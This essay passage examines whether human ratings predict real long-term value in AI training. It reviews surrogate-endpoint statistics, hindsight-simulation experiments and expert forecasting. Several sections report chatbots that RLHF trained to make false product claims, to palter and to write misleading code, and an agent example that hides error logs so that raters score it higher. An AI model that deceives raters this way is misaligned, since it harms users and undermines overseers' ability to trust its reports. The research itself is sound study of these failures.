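Prentice's discussion of breast cancer screening shows how hard the condition is to meet. Researchers wanted to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" then has to satisfy two conflicting requirements. It must be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out carry almost no risk of death, and narrow enough that screened and unscreened women face the same risk after an advanced diagnosis.

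Whether a surrogate works also depends on which treatments are being compared. Prentice suggests that blood pressure may work as a surrogate when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a rating that works for comparing two explanations of a tax rule may fail for comparing a blunt assistant with a flattering one.

He was "somewhat pessimistic" about how often any measure would qualify, and later writers have agreed. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for researchers who plan trials, calls his criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes the standard as probably unrealistic. A rating that does not meet the standard may still be useful, but developers need some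 other reason to trust it.

### A correlated measure can point the wrong way

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts the best-known medical failure, which involved a drug for irregular heartbeats. Patients with more irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart problems, and the drug reduced irregular heartbeats, so regulators approved it. Later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox: a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

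The same can happen with ratings. Suppose later value equals 2 × rating − 3 for an old version of an assistant and 2 × rating − 6 for a new one that is friendlier but leaves out important warnings. Within each version, ratings predict value perfectly. The new version raises the average rating from 3 to 3.5, but the missing warnings do harm that the ratings don't reflect, so the average value falls from 3 to 1.

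Evidence of cause and effect does not rule out the paradox either. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that a treatment can improve the surrogate on average, and the surrogate can improve the outcome on average, while the treatment still makes the outcome worse on average. This can happen when the gains and losses fall on different people. Suppose nine in ten users chat for amusement and one in ten asks about medicines. A new version raises rated quality by 1 point for the first group, whose later outcomes don't depend on quality. It lowers rated quality by 1 point for the second group, whose later outcomes worsen by 10 points for each point of quality lost. Average rated quality rises by 0.8 points, but the average outcome worsens by 1 point.

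*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together exclude the paradox. Applied to ratings, they are:

- Higher-rated responses tend to turn out better.
- The new version is at least as likely as the old one to exceed any given rating.
- Among responses with the same rating, those from the new version turn out no worse than those from the old one.

These conditions are more lenient than Prentice's, since they allow the new version to have benefits that the rating misses. Developers can use ratings alone to check the condition on exceeding any given rating, and past outcomes to check whether higher-rated responses turn out better. Unless they have another reason to believe that equally rated responses from the new version turn out no worse, they need outcomes for the new version to check this.

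Online platforms have the most experience with such forecasts. They often combine several early measures, such as clicks and return visits, into a surrogate index, which is a prediction of a long-term outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the usual assumptions. The groups in the experiment must be comparable, the early measures must capture the whole effect of the change on the outcome, and the link between the measures and the outcome must be the same in the experiment as in the data used to learn it. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) notes that changes often affect outcomes in ways the early measures don't capture.

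Forecasts often lead to the same conclusions as observed outcomes. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared 14-day forecasts with 63-day results at Netflix and found that the conclusions agreed about 95 per cent of the time. However, the forecasts identified only 65 to 79 per cent of the changes that would have been approved based on the 63-day results. Overall agreement can easily be high despite these misses if most tests show no clear effect over either period.

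Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. The experts thought short-term gains rarely become long-term losses, though they acknowledged that there is little systematic public evidence. They named changes to content quality as one exception. Facebook, for example, weakened its filters against clickbait and other poor content for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

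These findings suggest that early measures usually predict the direction of long-term effects correctly, which is somewhat reassuring for those who rely on ratings. But the platforms mostly predicted whether people would keep using a service, which may differ from whether it benefited them. Reversals are also more common for content quality, which is the closest parallel to an assistant that learns to please.

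### Where the best forecast comes from

Making the best forecast may require having seen past outcomes, for example when predicting whether a shopper will still like a television after a year. The doctors who prescribed the heart drug had a sensible forecast. Later trials revealed the danger, which the doctors probably would not have found by thinking harder about the same facts. Sutton's player likewise knew that the bad position loses 90 per cent of the time only from the results of many earlier games.

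This is a serious difficulty for the limited-foresight view. An unknown side effect recurs with every patient who takes the drug, and errors that recur in the same direction don't cancel. A defender could count the side effect as chance, since nobody had observed it by rating time and so nobody could have known about it, but could then no longer argue that chance averages to zero.

The platform experts came to a similar conclusion about surrogate indexes. Sigerson and colleagues report that a platform can't validate one without running at least some long experiments, and that an index generally works only for the kinds of changes it was built on. One participant described how a platform might notice that people who are active on day 7 are often active on day 60, and start sending notifications every 7 days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60 as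 it used to.

Defenders of foresight can still reply that the observed outcomes could come from earlier responses rather than the one being rated. Prentice likewise thought that a surrogate established in one screening trial might work for a range of similar screening programmes. A few well-studied outcomes can then support many ratings, as long as the new responses resemble the old ones. But training keeps changing the responses, so that resemblance is hard to rely on.

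## What happens when the AI can influence the forecast?

Training can select responses that raters happen to overrate. In the television example, the response itself caused the overrating, because the shopper based their forecast on the chatbot's false claim. An assistant that learns to cause overrating can do it in every conversation.

Liang and colleagues designed Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) to remove the incentive to mislead raters, who see simulated outcomes before they judge a response. Liang and colleagues released the paper in January 2025 and published it in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026.

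### Foresight value and hindsight value

The definitions separate the conversation from what the user does afterwards. The user leaves the conversation with an internal state, which includes their beliefs and perhaps their mood, and then acts and collects rewards. If the conversation ends at time T and we look N steps further, the two values are

foresight value = E_user[γ^T r_T + … + γ^(T+N) r_(T+N)]

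hindsight value = E_world[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(T+N) r_(T+N)]

Here E means an average over possible futures. Foresight value averages over the futures the user imagines, weighted by how likely the user thinks they are, while hindsight value averages over the futures that result when the user acts.

Suppose an 8K television is worth 5 to the shopper, any other set is worth −3, and buying nothing is worth 0. (These numbers are invented.) At first the shopper thinks set A has a 30 per cent chance of being 8K. Buying it then has an expected value of 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 3 = −0.6, so the shopper would not buy it. The chatbot's false claim raises the shopper's estimate to 95 per cent, and the expected value rises to 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 3 = 4.6. The shopper buys the set, which is not 8K and so is worth −3. The claim has raised foresight value from 0 to 4.6 and lowered hindsight value from 0 to −3.

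The chatbot also affects hindsight value, because its advice changes what the shopper buys. A good measure should reflect this effect, since good advice works by improving people's choices. But although the chatbot can change what the shopper expects from a television, it can't change the television itself.

This argument assumes that people can accurately judge the rewards they have already received. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them that the assets are growing. If users learn about outcomes only from the AI, it can inflate their hindsight ratings as easily as their forecasts.

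### Training on simulated purchases

Most of the experiments take place in an imaginary online shop. Each product has eight features, such as resolution or screen size, and the product data may list a feature as present or absent, or leave it out. The chatbot sees these data, but the customer sees only the prices. The customer needs one particular feature and prefers the cheapest product that has it.

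In training, a language model plays a customer who talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy one of three products. The simulation then reveals whether the purchase has the required feature. The simulated customer judges the service only after that, usually by comparing the chatbots of two shops, and these judgements are used to train the chatbot. For comparison, Liang and colleagues trained other chatbots on judgements made before the outcome appeared.

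The experiments used two training methods. In PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the standard method, a reward model scores new responses during training. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the model on a fixed set of preferences, without a separate reward model. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b, a small language model from Meta. True utility measures how well the customer's decision served them.

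| Method | Feedback | Normalised rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Hindsight simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Simulated hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate feedback produced chatbots that earned nearly perfect ratings and led customers into bad purchases. The damage was greater with PPO, as one would expect from Goodhart's law, because PPO can search for flattering answers outside the fixed set of preferences.

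Llama-3.1-70B, a model ten times larger than the assistant's, simulated the outcomes for most of the hindsight results. When the assistant's own model simulated them instead, it was less accurate, but true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. The simulator therefore doesn't have to be much more capable than the assistant. In this shop, it mainly has to determine whether a television is 8K without treating the assistant's claims as evidence.

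The effects also extended beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up facts, the original Llama-3-8b averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate feedback averaged 0.43, and the version trained on simulated hindsight averaged 0.50.

### What shoppers thought before and after

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8b on 200 people. Each participant shopped for one product, asked the chatbot about its features or price, decided whether to buy, and immediately rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

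| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating (1–5) | Hindsight rating (1–5) | True utility | User regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

People who rate only the pleasure of a chat have no reason to change their rating when the television turns out to be wrong. These ratings did change, which suggests that many of them contained a forecast. For a rough estimate, suppose that the change in a participant's rating depended only on whether they had regrets, not on which chatbot they used, and that the regret figures apply to everyone. The two rows then imply that regretful participants lowered their ratings by about 2.1 points, while the others raised theirs by about 0.6.

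Participants had discovered that the chatbot misled them, and some may have lowered their ratings for its dishonesty as well as out of disappointment with the product. The second rating also asked about long-term satisfaction, but this change of question can't explain much of the drop, since the other chatbot's average rating barely changed.

Immediate ratings of the two chatbots differed by only 0.05 points, while their true utility differed by 0.59. Prentice's condition for a surrogate is that a given score should mean the same outcome whichever chatbot earned it, and that condition seems to fail badly here. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot, but there was no significant correlation among those who used the other one. Ratings may therefore be a good measure of an honest assistant but not of a misleading one, and a developer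 who sees only the ratings won't know which case applies.

The study covered few distinct conversations. Each of the 200 participants worked through one of ten scenarios, and the researchers had generated the chatbots' replies in advance.

### What the theorem proves

Liang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for hindsight. Let D be the true difference in total reward between conversations A and B. If a rater sees N steps of what follows, the chance that they prefer A lies between

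σ(β(D − b)) and σ(β(D + b)), where b = γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the same formula that links scores to choices in a reward model. β measures how reliably the rater picks the better option. The error bound b is the largest difference that rewards after step N could make, and it shrinks as the rater sees more steps.

In one example, the discount factor is 0.9, rewards span a 1-point range at each step, and β = 1. If A is truly 1 point better than B, a rater who saw everything would prefer A 73 per cent of the time.

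| Steps of hindsight | Error bound b | Possible chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | almost 0 to almost 100% |
| 10 | 3.14 | 11% to 98% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 72% to 74% |

In this example, the rater can still prefer the worse conversation most of the time with ten steps, but not with 50. The number of steps needed grows quickly as the distant future matters more. With a discount factor of 0.99, it takes 756 steps to bring the bound below 0.05.

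In the theorem, Liang and colleagues treat ordinary RLHF as the case N = 0, in which the rater counts nothing that happens after the conversation. This conflicts with their definition of foresight value, in which a rater at the end of the conversation forecasts future rewards over an arbitrarily long period and may be wrong. In the language of preference models, the theorem treats a rating as a partial return and shows that the rating improves when it covers a longer period.

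The proof therefore doesn't show that observing outcomes is better than forecasting them. A rater with accurate beliefs could forecast the whole future at N = 0 and be right on average. Even a flawed forecast may do better than a short period of hindsight. Suppose a forecast of the difference between A and B is off by e points at every later step. The discounted errors add up to e × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9e, which is below the ten-step bound of 3.14 if e is less than about 0.35. A rater who has seen ten steps can also forecast the rest, which the theorem doesn't allow for.

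The proof also doesn't involve the AI's influence on beliefs, which is the main reason Liang and colleagues give for using hindsight. The theorem can't explain why their experiments worked so well either, because the bound is still 8.1 if we count the reveal of the product as one step. One step was enough because a shopper who learns that a television isn't 8K knows most of what matters about it.

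The argument for hindsight therefore depends on the definitions and the experiments. They show that misled raters give bad feedback, but perhaps raters could avoid being misled by being more suspicious or working harder.

### Can raters protect themselves?

Lang and colleagues had already studied raters who see only part of what an AI system does. Liang and colleagues consider this separate from their own problem, in which raters fail to predict the future. The two problems overlap in the shop, where the shopper mispredicts next week because she lacks information the chatbot already has.

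In one example from Lang and colleagues, an AI agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log that a rater reads. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and no attempt is worth 0. When the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80 per cent chance that it never tried. A visible failure gets −5, but a hidden one gets 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1, so training favours hiding the errors. If the rater always assumed that an empty log hid a failure, the agent would gain nothing by hiding errors.

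But suspicion can also lead a rater to underrate good work. In another example, the normal log shows no output when an installation succeeds, so a suspicious rater may conclude that the agent did nothing. The agent may then learn to print a long report that the rater would rather not read, to prove that it did the job.

Lang and colleagues prove that when RLHF and the true goal favour different behaviour, the behaviour that RLHF favours must show at least one of two failures compared with the truly best behaviour. The first is deceptive inflation, in which the AI earns a higher score by making raters overestimate it more. The second is overjustification, in which the AI makes raters underestimate it less but delivers less real value. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

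Lang and colleagues also describe a case without this problem, though they call it unrealistic. A rater who knew exactly how the AI behaves and reasoned perfectly could estimate its average performance without watching it, so forecasts would be as good as outcomes on average.

A follow-up to RLHS suggests that raters in the shop could gain little from being suspicious. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same chatbots on 3,600 scenarios. The cheapest product had the required feature in a third of them and lacked it in another third. In the rest, the product data had no information about the feature. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had it.

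| Product data | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the data supported 73 per cent of the chatbot's positive claims (87.5 / (87.5 + 20.9 + 11.8)). Afterwards, they supported only 39 per cent. A shopper who knew the second figure could discount the claims and be right on average, but would still struggle to tell true claims from false ones, because the trained chatbot's claims are less informative. The untrained chatbot claimed a feature 7.4 times as often when the product had it as when the product lacked it, and the trained one only 1.4 times as often.

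The chatbot itself seems to keep much of that information. Liang and colleagues estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it gave to answers in a multiple-choice test. They concluded that training had made it less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about what the truth was.

Checking individual statements may not solve the problem either, because a rater can find every sentence true and still make the wrong forecast. The researchers also studied paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. Before RLHF, paltering was associated with a drop of 0.49 in the customer's utility, with other misleading tactics held constant. After RLHF, the drop was 0.89, which made paltering the most harmful of the four tactics they measured.

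### Raters who tried harder

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured raters' effort more directly. It asked people to check answers an AI gave before and after RLHF training. In one task, raters had three minutes to decide whether an answer about a long passage was correct. In the other, experienced Python programmers had ten minutes to check a program and could run their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts.

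Training increased raters' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved the answers. For the reading task, the researchers used one reward model trained on general chatbot preferences and another trained on judgements of similar reading questions. Raters made more mistakes in every case. The last column counts only questions that the AI got wrong both before and after training.

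| Task | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, specialised reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Some wrong programs passed every test a rater wrote. Training had encouraged this, because a program had to pass only the two simplest tests for each problem to earn the reward.

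Later work casts doubt on the account of how the AI became so misleading. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model for the reading task was given the question, the two possible answers and the AI's argument, but not the passage. It could therefore reward a plausible argument but had no way to check it. The AI was given only the beginning of each passage, which left out the information needed for the correct answer in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases. Roughly a third of the programming problems were also missing part of their text.

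Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strongly it affects normal training, where developers would try to avoid such gaps. They didn't repeat the human part of the study, so its results are still evidence that careful people with little time often accept a persuasive wrong answer. The experiment is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such answers.

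### Giving raters the facts

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the reading task with the general reward model, but gave both the AI and the reward model the full passage. They also switched to a newer AI model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and the AI no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as it had in the original experiment. The full passage therefore seems to explain most of the improvement.

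This result supports the view that better foresight is enough. The passage contained the answer, so the reward model could score responses without observing their consequences. When the reward model had access to the passage, the AI had more to gain from answering correctly than from merely sounding correct.

The same explanation may apply to RLHS. The hidden facts about the televisions already existed when the shopper gave the immediate rating, and the training used no real outcomes. Simulated hindsight changed both what raters knew and when they gave their ratings, so its success doesn't show that the timing mattered. A better test would include a third group of raters who read the product data immediately after the chat, before any purchase. If their ratings trained an equally good chatbot, the problem would have been that the shopper lacked information.

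An informed rater might even do better than one who sees the outcome. Liang and colleagues give an example with three dishwashers. A costs 950 dollars and B costs 770 dollars. Both have adjustable racks, and the data for C don't mention racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot told a customer who needed adjustable racks that only A had them. The customer bought A, which worked as promised, and had no way of learning that B would have saved 180 dollars. A rater with the product data could have spotted the mistake immediately.

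The outcome was uninformative because it showed only what followed from the customer's choice. Similarly, if a chatbot wrongly said that no product was suitable, the customer would leave and learn nothing more. Liang and colleagues also tested a version called oracle hindsight, in which the rater sees full information about every product. The rater then has everything an informed forecaster would have had, plus the result of the purchase.

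Even a rater with product data has to predict what the user will do with the advice, because its value also depends on that. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) illustrates the danger of predicting wrongly with a choice between two paths, one of which is faster but requires more skill to avoid disaster. A rater who wrongly expects the trained agent to be skilful may prefer the fast path and so train the agent to take a path it can't handle. Similarly, a rater may approve of correct but complicated tax advice that most users will misapply. The simulated purchases avoid some of this guesswork, because a simulated customer acts on the advice before anyone rates it.

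Developers could also leave the rater uninformed and correct for the rater's false beliefs. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes gave it positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers knew that an evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, they could conclude that the evaluator valued grasping and train the robot to grasp. In the shopper's case, the rating of 4 would count in favour of selling real 8K televisions, not of claiming to sell them.

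This approach requires developers to know what raters believe, and even that may not be enough. Lang and colleagues tried a similar correction in four simple simulations. It produced the best behaviour in three of them, while ordinary RLHF did so in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings fitted several goals and the program happened to learn a good one. Lang and Forré prove under what conditions this ambiguity disappears, but they haven't tested their method on real raters.

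### What a simulation can't reveal

Giving raters more facts or a simulated outcome helps when a person or model already has the relevant information. If the simulator treats a harmful drug as safe, its simulated patients will recover, and the rater will approve of the prescription. Simulated hindsight prevents the assistant from talking the rater into a false belief, but it can't correct errors already in the simulator. Training may also lead the assistant to give advice that scores well only because of those errors.

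Liang and colleagues used simulated raters as well as simulated outcomes in training. To check the raters, they asked 30 people to judge each of ten scenarios, and the simulated raters' choice matched the majority every time. This is encouraging but can't establish very high accuracy, because a simulated rater that agreed with people only 74 per cent of the time would still match all ten in about one test in 20. The simulated customers' actions matched those of real people 95 per cent of the time, though in a shop with only four possible decisions.

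*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) presents the first systematic study of how the choice of simulated user affects an assistant's ability to work with real people. Most earlier projects simply told a language model to play the user. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), a model predicts how people will react to recommended items, such as books. When researchers changed a person's past ratings from five stars to one, the predicted interest in similar items fell sharply. The model therefore responds to a person's history, but it predicts engagement with a recommendation, which may differ from benefit to the person.

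The chatbots in the RLHS experiments were also small by current standards, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A stronger assistant might mislead raters in ways that are harder to detect, though better simulators might foresee more of the damage. Liang and colleagues expect their method to improve as simulators do, but they acknowledge that one simple question about an outcome may not capture a long chain of effects.

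Even the 200 real participants experienced little of what would follow a purchase. Half of them finished the study in under five minutes, and none received a television. They learned that a product lacked a feature and then imagined how satisfied they would be with it, so their hindsight ratings were still partly forecasts, though better informed. The study can't show how either the foresight or the hindsight ratings would compare with ratings given after months of use.

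## Do experts foresee what ordinary raters miss?

A tax adviser rating a chatbot's tip about home offices may have two advantages over the user who asked for it. The adviser may know more about the case, for example that the user is an employee. The adviser may also have learned from past clients what tends to happen after such advice, for example that the tax office rejects most home-office claims from employees, or that people told to keep receipts soon stop.

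Developers can give any rater the facts of a case, but knowledge of what tends to follow has to come from outcomes that the expert or someone else has observed. If experts already have that knowledge, developers could use their immediate ratings instead of waiting for the long-term consequences. But years of experience don't guarantee it, and experts learn much less from experience in some fields than in others.

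### When experience produces skill

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein were surprised to find that they mostly agreed about expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, while Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition failed. Both treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue calls up something the expert has stored in memory. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, for example, could spot infants with dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found cues that were not yet in the medical literature.

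This kind of skill needs an environment in which some cues reliably go with some outcomes, and long practice with quick, clear feedback. Outcomes can still be uncertain, since poker players can learn which bets are good even though good bets often lose. Experience doesn't help where the cues don't exist. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected long-term political forecasts from experts and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

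Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, spreading the disease and making his predictions come true. A rater whose only feedback is whether colleagues agree could likewise grow more confident without becoming more accurate.

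Experts are also rarely good at everything in their field. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Psychotherapists and financial professionals, for instance, may get ample feedback on short-term judgements, but the feedback on their long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". An expert may therefore predict a response's effects this week correctly but predict its effects next year no better than anyone else. Experts also can't feel which of their judgements are unreliable. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and was sure he could tell how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt as certain as before.

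Paid annotators almost never get such feedback, and a user who does may not connect a penalty in spring with a chat the previous autumn. Experts do learn from their ordinary work, because an accountant hears which claims the tax office rejected and a doctor sees which patients come back. But those outcomes followed advice that the expert gave in person to someone who could ask questions, so they are a poorer guide to what a stranger will do with a chatbot's written answer.

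Training an AI system on expert ratings may correct for experts' inconsistency. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality tests. The researcher built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements, then compared clinician and model on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, because they removed the day-to-day variation in how a person judges the same case. A reward model trained on one expert's ratings could become more accurate than the expert for the same reason. But it would also copy every mistake the expert makes consistently, and experts are likely to misjudge long-term effects consistently.

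### Spotting a good teacher

Teaching is a useful test of expert judgement because schools can later measure how much pupils learned. Strong, Gargani and Hacifazlioğlu (2011), in *Do we know a successful teacher when we see one?*, showed people videos of lessons and asked them to pick out the effective teachers. The researchers already knew which teachers were effective from value-added scores, which estimate how much a teacher raises pupils' test results above what would be expected of those pupils.

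The differences between the teachers were large. The second and third experiments in *Can we identify a successful teacher better, faster, and cheaper?* (Gargani and Strong, 2014) used eight teachers from Tennessee. Four had scored at least half a standard deviation above the district average in each of the previous three years, and the other four at least half a standard deviation below it.

The judges largely agreed with one another but did no better than chance. Coe, in *Classroom observation*, reports that experienced teachers and head teachers got fewer than half right in both experiments that used untrained observers. According to a teacher educator's online summary of *Do we know a successful teacher when we see one?*, schoolchildren, who took part only in the first experiment, were the most accurate group, though still not very accurate. In the third experiment, trained observers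 using a well-known scoring instrument got no more than 50 per cent right. Eight teachers is a small sample, so the study can't rule out modest skill, but it is evidence against the idea that good teaching is obvious to people who know the job.

The videos did contain useful cues, since some items on the scoring instrument, those about particular teaching behaviours, predicted how much pupils gained. According to the same summary, judges relied heavily on whether pupils looked engaged. Coe makes the general point that observers cannot see learning, so they rely on signs such as busy pupils and an orderly room, which can be present when nobody is learning.

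Gargani and Strong then used outcomes to decide what observers should look for. They began with eleven items and dropped or reworked those that had little relation to pupils' gains, which left six, including the lesson's objective, the teacher's questions and the time pupils spent on the task. In an early test, two undergraduates with no teaching experience used a longer version and sorted all six teachers correctly, which would happen by chance about once in 15 tries. A harder test used 27 teachers, nearly all new to the project and many close to average. After watching 20 minutes of a lesson, one group of raters placed 78 per cent of the teachers on the correct side of the district average, and another placed 70 per cent. Guessing would have given about 51 per cent.

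Gargani and Strong were testing their own instrument, and the two groups' scores correlated quite differently with pupils' gains that year, at about 0.4 and 0.2. Still, the result suggests that raters need not have learned from outcomes themselves if someone else has done so and written the lessons into the questions. AI developers could do the same by comparing past responses with what happened to the people who used them, then giving annotators a short list of what mattered. However, Goodhart's law would apply to that list too.

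Education Next's *Can You Identify Good Teachers Just By Watching Them?* describes a study in Cincinnati, where scores from structured classroom observations also reliably predicted pupils' gains in mathematics and reading. A large project funded by the Gates Foundation, which trained its observers thoroughly, found a real but weak link between observation scores and teachers' value-added scores. Inglis (2019), in *Evidence in Education*, gives correlations between 0.13 and 0.28 for seven aspects of teaching. Classroom management had the highest correlation, but it accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in value-added scores (0.28² ≈ 0.08).

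Inglis also describes a case closer to a chatbot's explanations. Lara Alcock, a mathematics lecturer at Loughborough University, created e-Proofs, which show a proof on screen while a recorded voice explains each line. Students rated them 25.5 out of 32 on average. Colleagues liked them too, and after expert review a funder awarded £80,000 to make more.

Somali Roy, a doctoral student, then measured what students learned. In one study, 49 undergraduates spent 15 minutes studying a proof, either as an e-Proof or as a textbook page, and took a comprehension test immediately and again two weeks later. E-Proofs led to worse retention than the textbook, although students felt they had learned more from e-Proofs. Inglis attributes the worse retention to e-Proofs giving students explanations that they would have benefited from working out themselves.

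The students and the experts made the same mistake here, so adding expert reviews to student ratings only made everybody more certain. An assistant that explains everything smoothly might win approval for the same reason, and a mathematics expert who checked its explanations would find nothing wrong.

### Forecasting the results of experiments

Researchers have also asked experts to predict the results of experiments. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, paid online workers to press two keys in turn for ten minutes. Each of the 18 versions of the experiment had about 550 workers and used a different way to motivate them, such as piece rates, donations to charity or comparisons with other people. After seeing the results of three versions, 208 academics in economics and psychology predicted the results of the other 15.

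The experts' average forecast was good, with a correlation of 0.77 with the results. It beat 96 per cent of the individual experts, because averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person. Averaging just five forecasts helped a lot. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and people who had worked on a topic were no better at predicting results on it.

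Students and online workers predicted how hard people would work less accurately than the experts did, but they ranked the versions just as well. A typical individual in any group had a rank correlation with the results of about 0.4. The online workers' average forecast had a rank correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.83 for the experts' average. RLHF raters who compare two responses only have to rank them, and in this task, at least, experts had no advantage at ranking.

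Predictions about everyday behaviour have been less accurate than predictions about key pressing, an artificial task with an immediate result. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, reanalysed five forecasting studies with 640 behavioural scientists in total, including the key-pressing study. Several of the studies concerned nudges, which are small changes in how people receive a choice or a reminder.

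| What the scientists predicted | Average forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra gym visits a week from an exercise programme | 2.5 | about 0.17 |
| Extra flu vaccinations per 100 people from text messages | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Rise in the desired behaviour from a nudge (percentage points) | 4.98 | 1.61 |
| Chance that a published psychology result can be repeated | 54% | 32% |

For each of the first three rows, a forecast of no effect was more accurate than the scientists' forecasts. For the last row, the scientists would have done better by giving every study a 50 per cent chance. In the key-pressing study, economists' forecasts were no more accurate than straight lines drawn through the three results they had seen. This is compatible with the correlation of 0.77, because Bowen scored individual forecasts, while DellaVigna and Pope's correlation is for the average of 208 forecasts.

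The errors in the table mostly run in one direction, so averaging more forecasts wouldn't remove them. In RLHF, such errors would do harm if they favoured one kind of response. For example, an expert who overestimates how often people carry out a plan would tend to prefer a demanding exercise programme to a modest one.

Researchers disagree about whether experience with outcomes corrects this. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020), the study behind the third row, found that most forecasters overestimated the effects of nudges, but that people who worked with nudges in practice were "almost perfectly calibrated". Bowen grouped the same forecasters by how many nudge trials they had run. Those who had run more than five still overestimated by 2.2 percentage points, compared with about 3.6 for those who had run none, and the difference was not statistically significant. The two groupings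 don't match exactly, since an academic can have run many trials. Both results are in the direction Kahneman and Klein would expect, with smaller errors among people who regularly see how their trials turn out, but the evidence that experience removes the error is weak.

The gym forecasts come from *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021). Thirty scientists designed 54 four-week programmes to encourage exercise, and the researchers tested them on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. The programmes significantly increased visits in 45 per cent of cases during the four weeks, but only 8 per cent had a measurable effect afterwards, so even an observed short-term result was a poor guide to whether a programme would change people's habits. Impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would work best.

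Collins (2022), in *Megastudy scepticism*, objects that the forecasting test was too weak to support that last finding. Each judge saw only three programmes, so each programme received five forecasts from practitioners, nine from academics and 17 from laypeople. The best programme differed significantly from fewer than half of the others, and the experiment couldn't distinguish most of the programmes, so it gave no reliable ranking against which to score the judges. Collins accepts that the judges overestimated the effects by roughly a factor of ten.

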